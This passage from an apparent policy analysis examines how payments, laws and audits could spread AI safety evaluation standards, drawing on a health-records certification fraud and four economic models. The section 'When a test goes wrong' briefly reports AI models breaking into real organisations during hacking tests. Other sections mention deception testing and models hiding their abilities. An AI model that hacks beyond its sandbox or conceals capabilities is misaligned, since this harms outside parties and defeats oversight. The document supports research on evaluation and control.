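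Developers had a strong incentive to exploit this, although the subsidy went to their customers. Doctors who took part in the programme received an average of $31,000, according to Everson and colleagues. If a developer had 10,000 such customers, about $310 million in payments to them depended on its certificate, and it could expect to lose many of them if it failed certification. The subsidy raised the value of passing by the same amount whether or not the software worked, and customers had less reason to ask about faults because a certified system brought in the payment anyway. Large domain registrars likewise skipped security practices that nobody checked, but here the alleged deception concerned the check itself.

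Hospitals could also admit more Medicaid patients to reach the 10 percent share needed for Medicaid's subsidy. A hospital with 7,000 discharges and 9 percent Medicaid patients got no subsidy from Medicaid, but about 80 more such patients would have qualified it for roughly $317,000 in the first year. Dranove and colleagues estimate that a hospital loses about $770 on each Medicaid patient, so the extra patients would have cost it about $62,000. They calculate that 86 percent of hospitals below the threshold could have profited this way, though they did not observe any doing so. This kind of gaming would at least have got some poorer patients into hospital beds, whereas software that fails to warn of a dangerous drug combination can kill someone.

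The lawsuit began with Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and Delaney received about $30 million. It is unclear how common such deception was, because this case came to light only when an informed outsider reported it. The reward probably deters developers more than the original test did, since an employee or customer can see how the software behaves after it has passed.

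The settlement was meant to supply the checking that certification had lacked. It required an independent organisation to review the company's quality controls for five years and report every six months. The company also had to give customers updated software and, if they asked, transfer their records to a competitor's system, both free of charge.

In 2015 ONC proposed inspecting certified products "in the field", meaning in the clinics and hospitals that used them. Developers later also had to submit plans for testing their products in real use. In an October 2026 rule, ONC dropped that requirement and required developers to report results only for certain interfaces that let other programs retrieve data, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule also removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria. It left the ban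 on information blocking unchanged, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC may still return to its proposals to amend the ban.

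## The present market for AI safety evaluation

The hospital programme had an official list of criteria, and approved bodies tested record systems against it. AI safety has no equivalent that developers, evaluators and customers all accept. At the end of 2026 several organisations were testing the most capable models, each with its own methods, and at least six documents were candidates for a common standard. Governments had begun to require outside scrutiny of developers, mostly without specifying the tests.

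### Who tests the models, and who pays

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of the testing themselves and publish the results in reports called system cards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

An outside evaluator can find out only a limited amount without the developer's cooperation. If a chatbot refuses 100 out of 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous, the model may be unable to answer them, or a filter that someone will eventually get around may be blocking its answers. To tell which, the evaluator needs a version without the filter, which only the developer can supply. The evaluator also needs internal records and interviews to find out whether thieves could copy the model or whether managers overruled their own safety staff.

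Developers usually grant deeper access under a separate contract with each evaluator, on terms that outsiders rarely see. Developers can influence when the tests happen, what the tests cover and what the evaluator publishes. Two evaluators might therefore publish reports in the same format even though one had a month with an unfiltered model and the other had three days with the public product. A standard for comparing models would have to cover terms of access as well as the tests.

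The British and American governments each fund an evaluator within government. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, its standards agency. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American body access to new models before and after release. In June 2026 the US president ordered a broader voluntary scheme for examining frontier models (those at or near the state of the art) before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

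Outside government, evaluators include METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and compute credits from them. Apollo Research tests models for deception. In 2025 it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in the finished model's system card. Security firms test models for a fee.

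Even an evaluator that charges nothing depends on developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If METR still takes no fees, the pressure presumably comes from its need for access.

### When a test goes wrong

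Evaluators test whether a model can hack by letting it try, normally inside a sealed copy of a computer network. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The same month, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

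These mistakes were expensive for evaluators as well as developers. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. An evaluator that budgeted only for staff and computing time would have missed the costs of secure isolation, delay and legal risk.

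Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would legally protect good-faith testing if the evaluator follows established good practice. A small nonprofit might value that protection more than a grant, since one lawsuit could cost it more than several years of funding. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in liability, so that someone remains responsible for damage to outsiders.

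### Management standards, tests and assurance levels

The candidate standards do different jobs, and an organisation could adopt several at once.

| Document | Publisher | What it specifies | Tests of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International standards bodies | How an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | None fixed |
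| AIUC-1 (2025) | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Safeguards for businesses that sell AI agents | Repeated technical tests |
| AILuminate (2024) | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Prompts in 12 categories of hazard and a five-point grade | Fixed, with official prompts kept secret |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Industry body of large AI developers | Advice on assessing dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors | Methods described, none fixed |
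| EU code of practice (2025) | Experts convened by the European Commission | Commitments on assessing risk, securing models and reporting incidents | Required, but largely left to the developer |
| AI Assurance Levels (2026) | Brundage and colleagues | How much confidence an audit justifies | None fixed |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems. An auditor checks that a company has identified its risks, put somebody in charge of them and reviewed the results. Two companies could both earn the certificate even if one's model gave dangerous help in 1 percent of attempts and the other's did so in 30 percent. The certificate helps customers avoid careless suppliers, but they can't use it to compare the safety of different suppliers' models.

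It has nevertheless had the easiest start. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Companies already buy similar certificates for information security, so their staff know the process and auditors already offer it. The certificate also covers how a company works, which usually changes more slowly than its models.

AILuminate's results are closer to a ranking. MLCommons sends a chatbot thousands of prompts on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons, and uses other AI models to judge the replies. It bases the grade partly on how the chatbot's rate of unsafe replies compares with that of reference models. A chatbot can earn the top grade only if less than 0.1 percent of its replies are unsafe. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret, which guards against the kind of cheating alleged in the eClinicalWorks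 case.

AILuminate mainly measures what a chatbot writes in response to a prompt. An agent could decline every harmful request and still break into a company while carrying out a harmless request. Specialist evaluators test for hacking and other dangerous capabilities, but each uses its own tasks and scoring, so the results most relevant to catastrophic risk are also the hardest to compare.

The AIUC-1 standard combines management requirements with technical testing. It is meant for businesses that buy or sell AI agents, such as a firm that wants an agent to handle customer service. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance, which gives it a way to earn back the cost of promoting the standard.

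The AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade the audit itself:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 demands more again, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
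- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The level describes how thorough an audit was, regardless of its findings, so an AAL-2 audit could still conclude that a company is dangerous. The scale can therefore be used with any set of tests, and an evaluator could adopt it without abandoning its own methods. Readers could use it to decide how much weight to give each report, but not to judge which model is safer.

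They also want audit findings to expire. An audit could go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it, so each report would state the conditions under which it holds, and automated checks would monitor for changes between full audits. The hospital programme certified software that doctors then used for years, but evaluators of frontier AI would have to repeat at least some of their work with every important update. This makes adoption a running cost, like updating Windows Phone apps.

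Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1, all of which could gain from more auditing. They contributed as individuals, and given its admission that half of its own scale is out of reach, the paper does not seem written to sell audits. Still, its recommendations about demand for auditing deserve more caution than its description of present practice.

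### What evaluators already gain from a standard

The main gift to evaluators so far is free software. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source program for building and running AI tests. An evaluator who writes a test in Inspect can run it on models from different companies, and other evaluators can reuse it. Inspect resembles the free programming kits that helped the Model Context Protocol spread. However, two evaluators using Inspect may still ask different questions and score the answers differently.

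Grants have supported the development of tests more than the adoption of any one test. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, including new ways to evaluate models. Funding new tests can also increase the number of incompatible methods.

A California law gives auditors a stronger reason to pay attention to standards. From January 2029, anyone selling audits in the state of compliance with its AI laws must register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. To register, an auditor must submit a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST. The law does not specify which of them to use, so the sponsor of a new standard would want ISO and NIST to recognize it before auditors write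 their procedures.

The state will also offer a voluntary credential, Independent Verification Organization, to auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk. It must publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027. Its rules must allow auditors to reuse some earlier work, such as audits under ISO/IEC 42001, once they have identified what that work lacks. This favours standards that already have users, and most of those standards concern management.

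### What cloud hosts do

A cloud host can influence developers through how it displays their models. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft would add safety to a leaderboard for its cloud customers that already covered quality, cost and speed. The safety ranking would use one benchmark for hateful language and another for knowledge that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft did not need to pay developers to take part, because it could run published tests on the models it already hosted.

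Developers can train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or not, which weakens the tests. Hosts may also prefer a test that suits the models they sell. If each host designs its own safety ranking, a developer that sells through three hosts could come first on one ranking and last on another.

Few legal duties apply specifically to hosts. Illinois's audit rule applies to companies that train frontier models. However, a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* from before final passage allows penalties of $1,000 a day against any person who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. That wording could cover a host serving another company's model, which would give the host a reason to check the developer's paperwork but not to ask for test results.

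Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, are also not among the six companies that signed the White House accord. Google signed, but the commitments concern how a company develops and deploys its own models. Any duty to display safety results beside hosted models would have to come from another source.

### What deployers ask for

Government agencies are among the few deployers with both the size to demand evidence and a public reason to do so. In March 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies selling AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". Vendors would attest to and explain their own policies, which costs far less than an independent test but provides weaker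 evidence.

The Pentagon may ask for more, because Congress told it to produce a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The same legislation requires testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models that American intelligence agencies use. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that criteria as general as "safety" and "efficacy" could lead to box-checking unless agencies turn them into concrete specifications.

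A military buyer's tests might also not suit other buyers. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives wrong doses, while a bank wants to know whether it leaks account details. For procurement to spread one standard, buyers need at least a common core of tests, to which each can add its own.

Insurance could encourage testing among private deployers that governments do not reach. An insurer that must pay when an AI system causes harm has a reason to ask for tests and to charge less for systems that do well. But some insurers have sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. A bank whose policy excludes these risks gets no discount for choosing a well-tested model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies.

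A California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent audits of child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. This could create steady demand for evaluators, though for a narrower purpose than testing for catastrophic risk.

### What the law requires

| | Who faces outside scrutiny | Measured against | Timing | Penalty |
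|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Annual audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose to have an audit | State law | Auditor registration compulsory from 2029 | Removal of the auditor from the registry and possible enforcement |
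| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The company's own controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |

Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that neither California's 2025 frontier AI law nor New York's equivalent requires such an audit. Cooley dates the whole Illinois Act to 2028, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says that disclosure statements are required from January 2027 and audits from a year later. The text of the bill supports the 2027 date for disclosure.

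The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, examine its internal controls and report material departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report itself to the state.

This audit mainly checks whether a company does what it said it would do. Each developer writes its own framework, including the point at which it considers a model dangerous. If one promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds at 5 percent of hacking tasks and another waits until 50 percent, both could pass. The published reports may show the difference, but readers would have to work out what it means, which would be harder if the two companies used different tasks.

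TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards, auditors would make highly subjective decisions. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both could be right, because an accounting firm can check whether managers followed a written procedure without being qualified to judge whether the procedure would catch a model that hides its abilities.

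The fines are small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer the audit rule covers, and might be less than the price of a thorough audit. Developers probably have more to fear from customers and regulators learning that they refused an audit. The bill would let a developer comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The voluntary White House accord would probably not qualify.

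California regulated auditors before requiring audits. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own earlier work or to assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. It also specifies what a report must contain, including the scope, results, limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. This makes the format of reports more similar, but auditors still assess each company partly against its own standards.

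SB 813 rewards developers for having an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that estimates a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit would save an expected $1 million a year if an audit cut that chance to 0.9 percent. But Cooley warns that audit findings can also become evidence against a company, so a developer that expects a bad report and has no duty to commission one may choose not to.

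California may soon go further. In September Newsom brought forward some deadlines in the two laws, and in November he released recommendations for mandatory state standards and independent testing. The recommendations need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials would set baseline requirements, and licensed private organisations would turn them into test procedures. Unless those organisations agreed on the same procedures, a developer's result could depend on which of them ran the tests.

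CalMatters reports that the proposals include having the state assign auditors to companies and adding a surcharge to audit fees to pay for a public computing service. Unlike a subsidy, the surcharge would make audits more expensive. This would matter little where audits are compulsory, but it could discourage voluntary ones.

The EU has the most powerful regulator of the four. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools. The European Commission can demand information and can evaluate models, either itself or through experts it appoints. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

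The code of practice gives these developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which gives developers a reason to sign. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

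The EU's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as certain systems in hiring and credit scoring, include checks that a system meets the law's requirements. A change that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission can already act against the developer of a general-purpose model, but a bank that uses the model to assess loans therefore has less immediate reason to ask for test results.

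In the voluntary White House accord signed on 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could produce a common specification by committee, though evaluators and deployers did not sign the accord.

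On 3 December the companies and the government agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the year and put minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards are in place.

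## Models of incentives for AI safety

The payments described so far bought adoption of a standard, but the sponsor of an AI safety evaluation standard presumably wants safer systems in the end. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain informally why AI companies might invest too little in safety. Customers would pay more for safer products if they knew how safe each one was, but most buyers of AI systems cannot judge this. Some of the harm also falls on people who are not customers, and a company that takes more time over safety may lose the advantage of being first.

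Many companies might therefore want everyone to be careful, but none wants to be careful alone. Askell and her co-authors expect cooperation to be easier when a company loses little if the others don't cooperate, which is also why a guarantee against loss can help launch a standard. They accept that being first may not be worth much in AI, which would make the problem milder.

Four formal models make parts of this argument precise, and each tests some kind of payment.

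### A supplier and the firms that use its model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that deploy it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, but the supplier's does not. The players move in this order:

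1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is the firm's own safety training and $n$ is the supplier's. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because the supplier's general data suits each firm's task less well. The fraction is the cost of accidents that more training would prevent, and $a$ is everything else. Each firm adds training until the total reaches a target,

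$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of training and $A$ is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the supplier has already reached the target, the firm adds nothing.

Competition makes $A$ large. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but its rivals' losses offset most of that gain for the industry. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products), a cut in costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

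Tsoy also considers a measure that adds consumers' ordinary gains from buying the products. On that measure, the same five firms invest slightly too much, but they would invest slightly too little if their products were less similar (0.5 on the scale). Even this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it does not show that the firms invest too much for the public.

The supplier, by contrast, does too little safety training for industry profit, because its training helps every firm but it receives only part of the benefit through fees. If it gets half the benefit under a flat subscription, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the firms are still adding training of their own, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for industry profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate negotiations do not produce that payment.

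### Subsidies, fines and audits

A subsidy to the supplier may not improve safety. Suppose each firm's target is 100 units, of which the supplier's training provides the equivalent of 40 and the firm adds 60. If a subsidy raises the supplier's contribution to 70, the firm adds only 30 and the product is no safer. The subsidy saves the firms money, but its additionality, measured in safety, is zero. It improves safety only if it raises the supplier's contribution above 100, or if the firms were already adding nothing.

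A subsidy to the firms works better while they are still investing. If $\beta$ is 1 and the government pays half the cost of their training, their target rises by 41 percent and preventable accidents fall by 29 percent. A fine that doubled what each accident costs a firm would have the same effect on safety, since the target depends on the ratio of $b$ to $\lambda$. But the fine would reduce profits and might deter some firms from using AI, while the subsidy would raise profits at the taxpayer's expense.

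Tsoy treats an audit as a way to enforce a minimum level of safety. A minimum for the firms' products has no effect unless it exceeds the level the firms would choose anyway. A minimum for the supplier's model does not make those products safer if the firms would otherwise have made up the difference, but it can still save the industry money by moving the work to the supplier. Very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market. Dividing existing liability for accidents between the supplier and the firms changes nothing, because the supplier passes its share on in higher fees.

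These results depend on the details of the model. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one supplier and one firm, weak safety rules could backfire and reduce investment. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its omission of competition and bargaining among firms.

The model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and Tsoy excludes catastrophes. These errors happen often enough for a firm to see them decline as it adds training data, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes. A company that could cause more damage than it could pay for also has less reason to prevent it. Tsoy also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, with a well-designed audit and large enough fines. An AI safety evaluation standard would have to help make such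 an audit possible.

### Cheaper computing power in a race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a competition between AI developers for a single prize, with a risk of disaster. A sponsor, such as a government or a cloud company, first sets the price of computing power. The developers then simultaneously decide how much to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer with twice its rival's performance is twice as likely to win. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss.

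For each developer, performance $p$ and the odds $s$ of avoiding a disaster are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power it spends on performance and on safety, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that spending is. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly safety and performance improve with spending. The most important number is $\theta$, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

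When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$, and more likely if it is above. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster responds to a price cut by doubling both kinds of spending. Its chance rises to about 83 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5 but falls to about 77 percent if $\theta$ is 1.5. It is unclear which case is more realistic because, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

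A sponsor can also give one developer a discount. If the discount is big enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favored developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, this brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the sponsor likes. The discount would work less well if developers wanted high performance for its own sake, because the leader would then keep pursuing it even without a serious rival.

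Smaller discounts are riskier, even when they go to a more careful developer. Suppose, as an invented example, that either of two developers could cause a disaster. The careful one has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it and its rival 80 percent, so the chance that both avoid it is 76 percent. A discount might raise the careful developer's chance to 96 percent, but if its rival cuts corners to keep up and falls to 75 percent, the joint chance drops to 72 percent. If the rival got the discount instead, it would feel less pressure and might rise to 84 percent. The careful developer, which is less willing to cut corners, might fall only to 94 percent, making the joint chance 79 percent. Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern under many of the conditions they tried when "careful" means fearing a disaster more.

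The answer changes if "careful" means believing that safety is difficult. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, the sponsor does better to support the one that thinks it is hard. When their beliefs differ only modestly, the sponsor can do better to support the one that thinks it is easier. In some simulations with a high $\theta$, the best policy was to subsidise nobody.

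Jensen and colleagues checked that these results held by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically. The broad warning about small subsidies is more reliable than any particular threshold.

Much of the trouble arises because a developer can spend cheap computing power on performance as easily as on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work examine contracts that give a developer a discount for committing to a certain level of safety. This suggestion is the closest any of the four models comes to compute credits for adopting an evaluation standard, but they do not model these contracts or how the sponsor would check that the developer had kept its commitment.

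### Rewards and punishments between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe conduct with punishments for unsafe conduct. Two developers race over many rounds, and in each round both choose simultaneously whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that skips them moves $s$ times as fast, but if it wins, it has a probability $p_r$ of losing everything in a disaster. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

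If both developers skip precautions, they finish $s$ times sooner but keep their winnings with probability $1 - p_r$. When the prize is large, they do better if both are safe, provided $(1-p_r)s$ is below 1. With $s$ at 1.5, that means a risk above 33 percent. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so copying leads developers to safety without incentives only when the risk is above 78 percent. Incentives are therefore useful when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent.

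The developers in this model reward and punish each other by changing each other's speed of development, not with money. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Punishment usually reduces unsafe conduct more than reward does. It can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, whereas a reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. Rewards are also prone to free riding, because a safe developer does best by accepting help and giving none.

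Rewards do better than punishments in two situations. The first is when giving one slows the giver a lot but has an even larger effect on the other developer. Suppose a reward raises the other developer's speed by 3 units, a punishment lowers it by 3, and giving either one slows the giver by 1.5. Two safe developers that reward each other both go from a speed of 1 to 2.5, while a safe developer that punishes an unsafe one stops both of them. In a simulation with these numbers and a 75 percent risk, rewards led to less unsafe development than punishments did.

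In the second situation, the risk is low or unknown. If the risk is only 10 percent in the example above, both developers gain by skipping precautions, and effective punishment would slow them down for no benefit. Rewards do not have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when it is clearly dangerous.

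That advice is weaker for AI systems that could harm the public. In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so a gamble that is good for developers counts as good for society. Including harm to outsiders in the model would lower the level of risk at which punishment becomes worthwhile.

A subsidy from outside the race would also differ from the rewards in this model because it would not slow any developer down. If it raised safe developers' speed from 1 to above 1.5, they would beat unsafe rivals, and the conflict between speed and safety would disappear. Han and colleagues assume that a developer that takes precautions is safe at any speed. Jensen and colleagues' model gives a reason for caution, because if more capable systems are harder to make safe, helping careful developers go faster could add to the danger.

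### Paying the people who check

Evaluators need incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the same race, licensed by governments to check AI companies. The proposal for licensed private testers that California's governor released in November resembles this arrangement. In the model, the government first chooses how to pay the regulators. Each regulator then decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see this decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely.

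In the main example, a regulator that invests 1 in good methods catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and one that does not invest catches none. Companies behave safely only if their regulator has invested. The table shows what a regulator earns, after costs, under three ways of paying it 1.2.

| How the government pays | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
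| Payment only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to all, withdrawn if an unsafe company escapes detection | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment gives a regulator no reason to invest. A fixed grant to an AI safety evaluator has the same weakness if the funder cannot tell good work from bad, although an evaluator that cares about safety may do good work anyway.

Paying regulators only when they catch a violation also fails. Once a regulator has good methods, the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing for its investment. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty does not help, because the number of catches is still zero. Bova and colleagues add that bounties might tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. They also warn that a reputation system could act as a hidden bounty if it gave the most credit to regulators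 that reported the most problems.

The third scheme works because it pays for deterrence. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good methods, here 1. The payment would have to be larger if careless regulators sometimes caught companies by luck. If they caught each company half the time, for example, it would have to exceed 1.33.

It only partly solves the problem, because the regulators and companies in this model also learn by copying success. After a long period of good behaviour, some companies stop checking what their regulator does and stay safe regardless. Regulators can then save money by neglecting their methods, and unsafe conduct eventually returns. In the simulations, many but not all regulators invested where it was useful.

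The scheme also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does, and they stress that the government would need its own capacity to monitor AI companies. If it learned of only one failure in ten, a careless regulator would keep 90 percent of its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make good methods worthwhile. Because the government would still need its own expertise, it could delegate only some of the work to private regulators.

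Bova and colleagues also worry about slowing low-risk development, and they find that private regulators do this less than a government regulator with the same detection rate. Private regulators stop investing when they cannot deter companies, while the government regulator in the model always continues. This advantage matters less if AI systems could seriously harm outsiders, in which case Bova and colleagues accept larger payments and stricter detection.

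### The missing choice between standards

None of these four models contains competing evaluation standards with network effects. Tsoy's model and that of Jensen and colleagues both treat safety as a quantity and leave out how it is measured. In Han and colleagues' race, developers can see whether a rival took precautions. Bova and colleagues model imperfect detection, but in their model a regulator's methods work equally well whether or not other regulators use them. The general models of adoption payments include network effects but not safety.

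More recent research has not obviously filled the gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two newer models, both about the pace of development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts effort towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that developers struggle more to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other. The second result is a reason to want reliable tests, but it does not provide a way to predict which tests evaluators would adopt.

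Adding a network effect could substantially change the earlier conclusions. Suppose that in Bova and colleagues' example, regulators using good methods catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time only when most regulators use the same methods and can compare results. A regulator that adopts them alone catches each company just 20 percent of the time, which is too little to deter anyone. In their model, a regulator facing two unsafe companies keeps its payment only if it catches both, which a lone adopter would do 4 percent of the time. The payment would have to exceed 25 to make adopting alone worthwhile, compared with 1 when everyone adopts together. A payment of 1.2 would then leave two stable outcomes, in which either all the regulators invest or none does, as when studios and households each waited for the other to adopt a disc.

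## Whether inducements could spread an AI safety evaluation standard

The altered version of Bova and colleagues' example assumed that evaluators catch more unsafe companies when they share methods. If adopters of a safety evaluation standard do gain from one another's adoption, a sponsor could pay a few of them to start and then stop paying. If most of the benefit goes to people outside the market, adopters would have little reason to continue once the payments stopped.

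### Does a testing standard have network effects?

The clearest reason to expect them is comparison, which the Frontier Model Forum finds difficult without technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that each model's rate of dangerous failures is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. A bank that picks a model without comparable results should expect a rate of 5 percent. If it can compare $n$ models and choose the safest, it should expect a rate, in percent, of

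$$\frac{10}{n+1}$$

which is 3.3 with two models, 2 with four and 1 with nine. Each developer that joins therefore makes the standard more useful to the bank, but the first few matter most. Since a handful of developers make the most capable models, a standard could provide much of this benefit without reaching the whole industry.

Buyers can also save money by accepting the same report. If ten buyers each need an evaluation and 70 percent of the work is the same for all of them, sharing that part would cut their total cost from ten evaluations to the equivalent of 3.7. If only 20 percent is the same, the total would fall to 8.2.

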